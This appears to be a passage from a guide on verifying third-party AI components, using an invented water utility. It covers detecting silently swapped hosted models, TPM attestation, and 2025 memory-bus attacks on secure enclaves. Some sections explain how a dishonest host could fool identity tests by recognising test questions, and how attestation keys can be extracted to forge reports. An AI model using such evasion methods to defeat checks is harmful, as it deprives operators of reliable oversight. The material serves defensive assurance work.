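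A tool that matches answers to known models might have suggested Kimi, but only if Kimi was in its database. Cursor's extensive further training could also have hidden the resemblance. Asking the supplier is more reliable, and it may answer. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor published its training recipe for Composer 2 and followed it for Composer 2.5, which also starts from Kimi's weights. However, Cursor did not disclose the additional training data.

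The utility asks Developer B, through the supplier, whether the hosted model started from another company's weights. Developer B does not answer (an invented detail), so the utility adds the question to its list of known unknowns.

### Evading a test

A dishonest company can store a list of common test questions, send those to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Cai and colleagues point out that the company could also recognise reworded questions by measuring how similar they are to the originals. A test that asks for a random colour 50 times would be easy to spot.

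The company could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. The mixing can also be accidental. The Claude bugs affected up to 16% of requests to one model, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2026), and went undetected for weeks. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a host determined to cheat, and suggest proofs from the host's hardware instead.

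Developer B has little reason to deceive one water utility, so an unannounced update is the more likely problem. The supplier has a stronger motive to deceive it, because switching to a cheaper model would save the supplier money.

### What a detected difference means

A failed test shows that the answers have changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only its instructions and settings. When the instructions asked for lowercase answers, for example, one DeepSeek model failed the test at least 99% of the time. A customer who cited those failures to accuse its supplier of swapping the model would have been wrong.

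The change may also be harmless. In Gao and colleagues' coding tests, how much the wording differed explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A service can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. All three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on medical questions through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the amount of reasoning the model did before answering. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit the amount of reasoning without a reference copy.

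### The utility's monthly check

| When | What the utility does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | Records the version label | Changes that Developer B labels |
| Monthly | Asks Miao and colleagues' kind of questions, both through the product and directly to Developer B | Silent changes, and which company probably made them |
| Monthly | Repeats the 100 past jobs | Drafts that have become wrong |
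| Monthly | Checks the previous month's real drafts, about 40, against the parts and tools the crews used | Problems that a recognised test would hide |

For the direct questions, the supplier provides a key that gives access to Developer B's model without the supplier's instructions. If both sets of answers change, the cause is probably a change at Developer B. If only the product's answers change, the cause is probably in the supplier's part of the product. The same comparison would have helped with Claude Code in spring 2026, when the product got worse but the models, accessed directly, did not.

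The two sets of questions amount to 24 tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the utility would expect about one false alarm a year. It chooses a 1% rate, which means about one every four years, and repeats any failed test before contacting the supplier.

In this invented example, the product's answers change in May but the direct ones do not. The supplier explains that it added an instruction to keep drafts short, and the utility reminds the supplier that the contract requires notice of such changes. On the 100 past jobs, four correct drafts have become wrong and three wrong ones have become correct, so the score drops only from 85 to 84. An engineer reads the four new failures and finds that each leaves out the gasket. The supplier rewrites the instruction, all four drafts list the gasket again, and the utility stores a new set of answers for comparison in June.

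## Using hardware to establish a chain of trust

The monthly tests can suggest that Developer B has changed its model, but they cannot prove which model is running. The utility's own server has a related weakness, because the program that verifies the model files runs on it. An intruder who controls the server can make that program report success whatever files are loaded. Hardware can help with both problems, because a separate security chip can record what a computer loaded and sign the record with a key that the computer's software cannot read.

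### From the first instruction to the operating system

A computer starts in stages. A small program built into the hardware loads the firmware, the firmware loads a boot program, and the boot program loads the operating system. Each stage could tamper with the next, so a check run by the operating system cannot prove that the firmware that started it is intact.

The checks begin with a root of trust, a part that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing runs before it to check it. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the root of trust in AMD's EPYC server processors is code that AMD builds permanently into the chip.

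The root of trust hashes the firmware before starting it, the firmware hashes the boot program, and so on. Each hash is called a measurement, and the sequence is a chain of trust. Each stage sends its measurement to the security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which most servers already have. The TPM keeps the results in registers. Software cannot set the main boot registers directly, and can only add to them by this rule:

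new register value = hash(old register value joined to new measurement)

As a toy example, suppose every value has two digits and the "hash" of a number is its remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. In the last column, an intruder has altered the boot program, which changes its measurement from 27 to 35.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Register after a normal start | Register with the altered boot program |
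|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Boot program | 27 | 4127 gives 53 | 4135 gives 61 |
| Operating system | 63 | 5363 gives 28 | 6163 gives 52 |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 52 instead of 28.

The altered boot program cannot prevent its own measurement, because the firmware sends that measurement before the program starts. But the program could report a false measurement for the next stage. With this toy hash, it could report 39 for the operating system instead of 63, and the register would still end at the expected 28, because 6139 also leaves a remainder of 28. Real chips use a hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a false measurement that gives the expected result.

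The computer also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. Anyone checking the machine can repeat the calculation from the log, confirm that it produces the value in the register, and see which stage changed.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved code by having each stage check the next one's signature and start it only if the signature is valid. Measured boot records what ran but does not block anything. Many computers can do both.

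| What the intruder loads | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| An unsigned operating system | Refuses to start it | Starts it and records a different value |
| An old, signed version with a known flaw | Starts it, unless someone has revoked that version | Starts it and records a different value |
| A false version signed with a stolen key | Starts it | Starts it and records a different value |

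The record in the last column is useful only if someone reads it. But recording has an advantage in a water system, where a machine that refuses to start may cause the outage the intruder wanted. The utility uses both methods on the server that runs the models because its crews can manage without the scores for a while. It might prefer an alarm to a blocked startup on a computer that controlled pumps.

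### Asking a machine to prove what it loaded

Software on a compromised server could display any register value it liked. Remote attestation solves this by having the security chip sign the values for someone else to check. The utility uses a separate monitoring computer, which follows four steps:

1. It sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
2. The TPM signs the random number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
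3. The monitoring computer checks the signature and the certificate that connects the key to the chip's maker.
4. It compares the register values with the ones it expects.

If every step succeeds, the monitoring computer gives the server the password for the sensor database.

A fresh number does not prove that the answer came from the machine at the other end of the connection, because an intruder's server could forward the challenge to a healthy machine and return that machine's answer. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, reports that researchers at TU Dresden found a flaw in one method of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. Van Lare, whose company sells confidential computing software, recommends completing the attestation before sending any secrets. The utility has an easier job because it owns the server. A technician records the TPM's public key at installation,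 so an answer from any other machine fails.

The expected values need as much care as the key. Every legitimate update to the firmware or operating system changes them. If staff accept whatever values appear after an update, they could also approve changes made by an intruder. The utility therefore installs each update on an identical test server first and records the values there.

A report also describes what the server loaded but may miss what happened afterwards. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program leaves the boot measurements unchanged. The utility restarts the server every week to remove malicious code that exists only in memory, and it requires a new report after each restart.

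### Isolated environments, GPUs and model hashes

Whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read everything in its memory, which is a problem for a company that runs its model on a cloud provider's machines. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest and whose memory it usually encrypts. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The attestation report then covers what loaded inside the environment, and the customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's operating system.

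Large language models mostly run on graphics chips (GPUs), so protecting the main processor is not enough. Nvidia's H100 GPU can also run in a protected mode and produce its own attestation report. A customer needs reports from both chips and evidence that they are in the same machine. The technology for connecting the chips securely is still developing. Spoczynski and Melara can already hash models quickly on GPUs, but hardware attestation of the result has to wait for Intel's TDX Connect feature.

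To extend the chain of trust to the model, software that the hardware has already measured computes a hash of the weights before loading them and adds that hash to the report. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes adding a signed certificate for each answer. An auditor would check the chip's certificate, the signature, the register values, the hash of the model's file list and the hash of the answer.

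The TPM in this scheme signs the hash it receives without checking whether the record is true, so the certificate is only as reliable as the software that prepared the record. The auditor therefore has to compare the register values with those expected for a known version of the system. Without that comparison, a malicious program could run one model, submit the hash of another and still get a valid signature.

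A hosted service that offered this kind of proof could show the utility which model it was running, which the utility's monthly tests cannot do. Developer B does not offer it (an invented detail). Even if it did, the proof would not reveal a backdoor in the model's weights.

### Proving how someone trained a model

The same hardware can record training. Three research systems try this, and all of them are prototypes.

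| | Atlas | Laminator | AICert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | Which steps produced a model, from data to deployment | Facts about training data, training, accuracy or a single answer | Which code and data went into fine-tuning |
| Hardware | Intel TDX | Intel SGX | TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Added time | Under 8% for training | At most about 2%, except for single answers | No published figure |
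| Tested on | Fine-tuning of two kinds of language model | Six models with up to 14.7 million weights | A fine-tuning demonstration |

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs each step of training inside a protected environment, where software hashes every input and output, then signs a record. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data. The performance results are preliminary, and the design assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

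*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a supplier can prove a model's test score without showing the customer the model. A measuring program inside the protected environment hashes the model and the test data, runs the test, and signs both hashes together with the result. The pump supplier could use this to prove that its fault-prediction model caught 46 of 50 past faults in a test set whose hash the utility already has.

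Proving single answers added between 40% and 3,955% to the time each answer took. The highest figure comes from a tiny model that needed only 0.75 milliseconds per answer, to which attestation added about 30 milliseconds. At that rate, proving an hourly score for each of the utility's 150 pumps would take less than five seconds an hour. Duddu and colleagues also found a faster method, in which the hardware attests a signing key once and software uses that key to sign each answer. This cut the extra time for the tiny model to 0.88 milliseconds. Their results table gives that as an overhead of 1.17%, but 0.88 is 117% of 0.75.

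AICert uses a TPM's registers much as the toy example does. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the machine first records its own startup. The system then adds a hash of the training inputs to one register and a hash of the finished weights to another, and requests a signed report of the startup record and both hashes.

Aguirre and Millet (2024) overstate the case in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* when they write that this could let a customer confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The report identifies the data but does not show that it is clean, and Aguirre and Millet later acknowledge that the project has yet to address poisoned models and datasets. At publication, no outsider had audited AICert, and it worked only with data that was publicly available online, which would exclude the supplier's pump readings.

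### The attacks of 2025

Attestation depends on the signing keys inside the hardware staying secret. In 2025, three research projects showed that people with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat protected environments by placing a small device between the server's memory and its processor.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
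| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extract a signing key and forge reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Redirect protected memory and read or change it |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extract signing keys and forge Intel reports |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, and The Hacker News (2025) describes the affected systems. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. They intercepted the traffic with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools.

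The weakness is that server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value whenever the key is unchanged. Someone who watches enough memory traffic can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but it could protect much less memory.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports that made unprotected software appear to be running in a protected environment. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, without breaking Nvidia's GPUs directly. A customer therefore needs proof that the processor and GPU are in the same computer.

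Intel (2025) replied that such attacks were outside the protection it had promised, and declined to assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed to a memory-integrity mode that provides extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Battering RAM was specific to third-generation Xeon machines. Owners of the machines on which researchers demonstrated the attack would therefore need new ones to use that mode.

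AMD took a similar position, stating in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Nvidia also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects to these replies on the grounds that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The criticism is fair when a customer bought the technology to avoid trusting the people who run the servers, since those people have physical access to them. A customer worried about remote intruders loses much less protection.

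Intel has revoked certificates to stop forged reports from a demonstration program that the TEE.fail researchers put online, but it warns that a checker using an old copy of the revocation list will still accept them. The utility's monitoring computer therefore has to download a current list, or a technician has to bring one to it.

### Proving who controls the machine

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Several newer schemes instead prove which organisation controls a server, so that a customer can reject one held by an unknown party.

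AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a statement about the server's processor. Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, works with chips from several makers. The owner issues a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the customer checks that the same number appears in the attestation evidence. In tests, this added about five milliseconds.

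A forged report from another machine would fail this check, but one of the owner's technicians could still attach a device to a genuine server. Sakurai leaves the owner responsible for that risk and for hardware tampered with before delivery.

In a later attack, Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker must already control the host computer and be able to replace its firmware, as a dishonest cloud provider could.

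AMD designed the system so that a break in old firmware would not endanger new versions. The chip hashes its root secret repeatedly to produce a key for each version, with more rounds for older ones. The hash cannot be run backwards, so an old key does not reveal newer ones. However, anyone with the root secret can calculate every key, including the key for an update that AMD has not released yet. A report from a Milan processor showing up-to-date firmware is therefore weak evidence if the customer does not trust whoever controls the machine.

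### The trust that remains

Hardware reduces the number of people an operator has to trust, but the chip's maker is always among them. The maker certifies the signing keys, and customers cannot independently check most of the circuits. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also argues that governments could force chip makers to disclose keys. The writer, who works for a company building a blockchain on this technology, calls this speculative but considers it almost certain that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they ship.

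The post compares three cloud providers and concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator. Google signs the firmware that starts its protected machines, but outsiders cannot rebuild that firmware from published source code. On Azure, the hardware report covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and measurements of the customer's own system come through a virtual TPM that this layer manages. Amazon's Nitro system requires customers to trust Amazon outright.

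It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks the realistic benefit is making it too expensive for a provider to hand over customers' data when someone demands it. That protection is useful, but it falls far short of the claim that customers don't need to trust the provider.

The operator also has to trust the expected values, because neither attestation nor a signature can reveal malware that the supplier built in before publishing those values.

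### Hardware bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a machine's physical parts, ideally with the maker, model number and firmware version of each. An operator can search an HBOM as it would an SBOM. When Shen and Qin published their attack, an operator with HBOMs could have found every EPYC Milan server it owned and asked its cloud providers which processors they used.

The parts list is only the maker's claim about what it installed. Some makers sign the list at the factory so that the buyer can run a program to compare it with the parts in the delivered machine. This check can expose a swapped memory module or network card, but it would miss a counterfeit part that reports the expected model and serial numbers. Few lists name the makers of every small component. The utility also buys its most important server directly from the manufacturer, and a technician photographs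 the inside on arrival for comparison at later inspections.

### Old equipment without a security chip

Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades. The utility's pump controllers date from 2008 (an invented detail). They have no TPM and do not check signatures on their firmware, so they cannot take part in attestation.

The utility can place a small modern computer, called a gateway, between the controllers and the sensor database. The gateway uses a TPM to prove what software it loaded and to sign each batch of readings. This protects readings after they reach the gateway but does not show that a sensor measured the pump correctly, so the monthly checks with a handheld meter continue.

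Comparing a controller's program with a saved copy also helps, though a compromised controller might return the old program when a technician requests it. Limiting access to the controller is more dependable. The pump product only reads data, so the utility installs a one-way link that lets readings leave the control network but lets nothing in. An intruder on the model server then cannot reach the pumps through that link, regardless of the attestation result.

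### What the utility pays for

The utility compares the cost of each hardware check with the harm it could prevent. All the costs are invented.

| Component | Hardware check | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's release machine | Measured boot, with the signing key inside a security chip | €3,000 | Buy |
| Server for the two on-site models | Measured boot, remote attestation and model hashes | €4,000 | Buy |
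| The same server | Protected environment with a GPU | €15,000 | Decline |
| Fault-prediction model's training | Hardware-signed training record | Unknown | Wait for a mature product |
| Hosted model | Attestation by Developer B | Not available | Ask again at renewal |
| Pump controllers | Gateway and one-way link | €6,000 | Buy |

The case for a hardware check is strongest for the release machine. The utility earlier estimated the expected loss from a malicious update at €2,000 to €200,000 a year. If the check prevented a quarter of that loss, which is a guess, it would save €500 to €50,000 a year for €3,000. The low end does not cover the cost, but a single bad update could cost €10 million. Keeping the key in the chip prevents a thief from copying it and signing releases elsewhere. An intruder on the release machine could still try to use the key there, so two people must continue to approve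 each release.

The protected environment is harder to justify. It would protect the models from an intruder who had taken over the server's operating system, which measured boot cannot do. But its main purpose is to protect data from whoever runs the machine, which here is the utility itself. The fixed vibration alarm already limits the damage from false scores, provided it runs on separate equipment.

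Before relying on the new checks, a technician tests them by altering one startup file on the test server and turning secure boot off so that the server still starts. The monitoring computer should withhold the database password and alert the duty engineer. The fault scores stop until the engineer finds out what changed, but the pumps keep running.

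## Deciding whether to use a component and when to check it again

The utility now has its test results, a contract and a list of what it still doesn't know, and its managers must decide whether to switch on the pump product. Official guidance leaves this decision to them. New Zealand's NCSC, for example, leaves each organisation to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment. The managers can accept a component, accept it with restrictions, postpone the decision until they have specific evidence, or reject it.

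### A rule for deciding

The utility starts by writing down how much harm it will tolerate. The UK NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, joint guidance on connecting industrial systems to other networks, recommends setting risk thresholds in the business case and naming a senior manager who owns the risk. Limits set before the results are known are harder to relax for a product everyone already wants. The utility sets two limits (both invented for this example): no single wrong output may cut off anyone's water for more than four hours, and no technician may depend on a model for protection from injury.

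CISA also advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need. The utility tests its fixed vibration alarm on the 50 past faults, and the alarm catches 29. The fault-prediction model, retrained on the corrected labels, catches 48 (invented figures), so the model is worth considering.

For each proposed use of a component, the utility then asks three questions and stops at the first yes:

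1. If the component gave its worst credible output, would the harm stay within the limits? If so, accept it.
2. Could the utility keep the harm within the limits with restrictions that it can enforce and test itself? If so, accept it with those restrictions.
3. Could a particular piece of evidence, available by a set date, change either answer? If so, postpone.

If all three answers are no, the utility rejects the use.

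The worst credible output includes anything an attacker could make the component produce through its connections. The rule does not depend on how likely sabotage is, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Some of the evidence is therefore less important than it seemed, though evidence matters most where no restriction can contain the harm. A clean backdoor scan of the on-site language model is useful, but the restrictions on that model have to work even if the scan missed something.

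### The completed case

None of the three models qualifies for acceptance without restrictions. That decision would suit a component such as a model that suggests captions for the staff newsletter. All the results in the table are invented.

| | Fault-prediction model | On-site language model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence obtained | Catches 48 of 50 past faults; complete list of inputs where strong vibration gets a low score; valid signature | Valid signatures; an outside reviewer reproduced the compressed file; scanner found no fixed trigger; 3,000 acceptable answers | 85 of 100 past drafts correct; planners caught 12 of the 15 wrong ones |
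| Known unknowns | Who labelled the faults; full history of the training data | Developer A's training data; exactly what fine-tuning changed; any backdoor triggered by a topic | Training data; base model; undisclosed failures; which model is really answering |
| Worst credible effect | A failing pump looks healthy at a station without a spare, or at many stations at once after a malicious update | Advice omits isolating the power, and a technician dies | Weeks of wrong parts, or a leaked list of failing pumps |
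| Decision | Accept with restrictions, alongside scheduled inspections; postpone ending those inspections | Accept with restrictions, for 128 of the 150 pumps | Accept with restrictions, for drafts that a planner approves |

The fault-prediction model has two proposed uses, so each gets its own decision. Using it to send crews to extra pumps does little harm if the model is wrong. Using it to end scheduled inspections would save €150,000 a year (an invented figure), but would leave nobody to find the faults the model misses.

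Catching 48 of 50 faults is not enough evidence for that step, because a model that missed 12% of faults would still catch at least 48 about 5% of the time. The utility wants 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 10%, so crews keep visiting every pump on schedule and record whether the model had already flagged each fault they find. The model passes if it flagged at least 59 of the next 61 faults, which a model that missed 10% would do slightly less than 5% of the time. Crews find about 60 faults a year, so the wait costs roughly one year's savings. To keep the trial from running indefinitely, the utility drops the plan if the model has not passed within 18 months.

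For the on-site language model, the utility follows CISA's warning that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. Before any of the model's advice appears, ordinary software shows the technician the approved procedure for isolating the power. The model gives no advice on the 22 untested submersible pumps.

The supplier also offers an add-on that would stop a pump automatically when its fault score is high. The utility rejects it because it would need a connection to the control network, which could let a false model stop every pump at once. Testing could not remove that possibility, and a simple protective switch on each pump can already stop it when it overheats.

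### Restrictions that do not depend on the supplier

The restrictions come mainly from the CISA-led guidance of December 2025. Each has to work even if the supplier is mistaken or an intruder controls the supplier's product.

**Data flows only out of the control network.** CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out, so the AI system has no standing connection into it. A firewall can enforce this, but someone may later change a setting by mistake. The utility's one-way link is a data diode, which enforces the direction in hardware, so no setting can reverse it.

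Many network programs wait for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, and a diode blocks that confirmation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint advice on isolating vital systems, warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations in this way. The utility therefore uses a sending program that needs no reply and numbers each hourly batch. Every batch should hold 600 readings (150 pumps × 4 sensors), so staff can see any gap. A technician who believes false advice can still apply it to a pump.

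**The product gets the fewest permissions it can work with.** The UK NCSC says analytics systems should observe equipment and not command it. The pump product can read a copy of the sensor data and create draft work orders. It has its own account, separate from any employee's, so the logs show which actions it took. This arrangement is less convenient, because someone has to decide whether to allow each feature that needs more access.

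**A human approves anything that affects equipment.** CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. For systems that only advise, it suggests putting their recommendations through the operator's existing process for approving changes. But approval doesn't catch every error. In the utility's trial, planners caught only 80% of the wrong drafts, and they may catch fewer once they are used to good ones.

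**Alarms work independently of the model.** The utility's fixed vibration alarm doesn't use the fault score, but it reads the same sensors as the model, so a sensor that reports in the wrong units would cause errors in both. The utility therefore fits separate vibration switches to the 30 pumps (an invented number) at stations without a spare. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, a technician can often hear a worn bearing.

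**Crews can return to working without AI.** CISA advises operators to set thresholds for switching back to conventional methods and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. The utility stops using the scores if crews find two faults in a month in equipment the model had rated healthy, or if the server goes a day without passing its hardware check. The duty engineer can switch the models off without asking a manager.

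| Restriction | Cost (invented) | How the utility tests it |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | €6,000 a year with its gateway, plus site visits for repairs | Tries to connect from the model server to a pump controller |
| Minimum permissions | Two days of staff time a year | Tries to edit an old record with the product's token |
| Human approval | 25 hours a year (500 orders at three minutes each) | Slips in five wrong drafts a month, and a supervisor withdraws any that pass |
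| Separate vibration switches | €18,000 to install, €3,000 a year to maintain | Shakes each switch and listens for the alarm |
| Return to manual work | €150,000 a year while scheduled inspections continue | Turns off all three models for a week |

The last test covers all three models together because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolating only some systems may not reveal every dependency. The Directorate also recommends isolating systems in stages and agreeing in advance on what triggers each stage. If the supplier reports a break-in, the utility first blocks remote support and the update service, then disconnects the hosted model. It stops sending sensor data only if the model server itself looks compromised.

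According to Process Online's *ASD issues guidance for OT network isolation*, the advice covers isolation for up to three months, about as long as the contract requires the on-site models to run without the supplier. During a long isolation, the software misses security fixes, and staff have to carry files in on USB sticks, which may be infected. Disconnecting also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, as people in the industry caution in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

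### The register of approved versions

An approval covers one version of a component for one use, so the utility keeps a register of exactly what it approved. The entry for the on-site language model reads:

- **Version:** pump-advice 2.4.1, with the signed hash of every file in the package
- **Approved use:** suggesting causes and inspections for 128 listed pumps
- **Restrictions:** approved isolation procedure shown first; no access to the control network
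- **Evidence:** each test report, with its date and the hash of the file tested
- **Known unknowns:** three, with dates to ask again
- **Fallback:** version 2.3.0, then the printed manuals
- **Risk owner:** head of operations
- **Approval ends:** 1 December 2027

The model server checks the register and loads only the versions listed there. The utility cannot enforce this for the hosted model, so the register entry for that model holds its version label and the latest monthly test answers.

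### Events that reopen an assessment

A full assessment took the utility 40 working days (an invented figure). If every change required another one, staff would soon find reasons to skip it. After each event, they therefore redo only the part of the assessment that the event affects.

| Event | What the utility checks again | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Signatures, past faults or jobs, hidden behaviour | The old version keeps running, if the utility controls it |
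| New host | Data location, access, test answers | No data goes to the new host |
| New owner | Who can reach the data and the update service | Updates wait |
| Newly reported vulnerability | Whether the product uses the faulty code | Staff apply temporary protection or disconnect the product |
| Unexplained change in test results | The same test, then each part of the product separately | A second planner checks every draft |
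| Change at the utility | Performance on the new equipment or task | The model does not cover it yet |

The last row is easy to forget because the supplier has changed nothing. CISA notes that changes to an operator's own processes can make a model less accurate. If the utility replaced 20 fixed-speed pumps with variable-speed ones, the model might flag their normal vibration as a fault or miss a real one.

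An approval also ends after a year without any of these events, because the utility may not have heard about one.

### An exercise with a withdrawn model

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models kept working. Customers had no control over when the government lifted the restrictions, which it did after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

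The utility runs an exercise based on these events, with all the details invented, and the supplier agrees to take part. In the exercise, the supplier emails at 16:40 on a Friday that Developer B's model will stop at 17:00. The email goes to a purchasing manager who has left for the weekend, so the planners find out at 17:20, when a draft fails. The utility then adds the control room to the supplier's list of contacts.

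The overnight alarm summaries stop too, because they use the same developer's model. Nothing goes wrong, since the night staff already read the original alarm list.

On Monday the planners write orders by hand. Each takes 25 minutes instead of eight, which adds about three hours over a week of ten orders. The bigger problem is that the only current list of part numbers is inside the product, so a planner has to phone the pump manufacturer for a seal's part number. The utility then starts exporting the list every week.

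On Tuesday the supplier offers a replacement from another developer. It is not on the register, so the utility tests it on the 100 past jobs and asks where the new host stores data. The replacement gets 81 right, compared with 85 for the original. The utility accepts it for 30 days, with a second planner checking every order.

In the last stage, the original model becomes available again. The utility treats it as a new version rather than simply reconnecting it, because a restored model may differ from the one that disappeared. Fable 5, for example, returned with a new safety filter that Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the service sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. When the utility reruns the past jobs, six drafts that mention chlorine come from a different model, and two of those list the wrong valve.

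The utility repeats the exercise with the fault-prediction model, this time without letting anyone contact the supplier. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that CISA wants operators to plan for crises in which suppliers and the internet may be unreliable. The crews cope easily because they still visit every pump on schedule. That result will no longer apply once the utility ends the visits, so it plans to repeat the exercise with a reduced crew before anyone leaves.

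### How approvals go wrong

Approvals often remain in place after the evidence for them no longer applies. For example, when the supplier releases version 2.5 of the on-site model, an engineer might copy the old register entry and change only the version number. The entry would look complete even though nobody had scanned the new files. Recording the hash of the tested file beside each result prevents this, because the register can reject a report whose hash does not match the new version's file. Evidence about the supplier, such as an audit, has no file to match, so it needs an expiry date.

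Temporary exceptions are harder to end because removing them takes work and leaving them usually causes no visible trouble. During installation, the utility let one of the supplier's engineers connect to the model server from home for two weeks. Nine months later, the connection was still open. The utility now sets such access to close automatically, and the risk owner must sign each renewal. The UK NCSC says every attempt to use emergency access that bypasses normal controls should trigger the highest-priority alarm, which also discourages staff from using such access for routine work. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts weak forms of network separation only as a step towards something stronger.

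A restriction can also be removed by accident. In March, an upgrade to the maintenance system resets the product's token to the standard permissions, so the product can edit every repair record. In the register, the product is still listed as only able to create drafts. At the next monthly test, a technician tries to use the token to change an old record and succeeds. The utility cancels the token that afternoon, and the planners write orders by hand while staff compare the repair history with a backup from before the upgrade.
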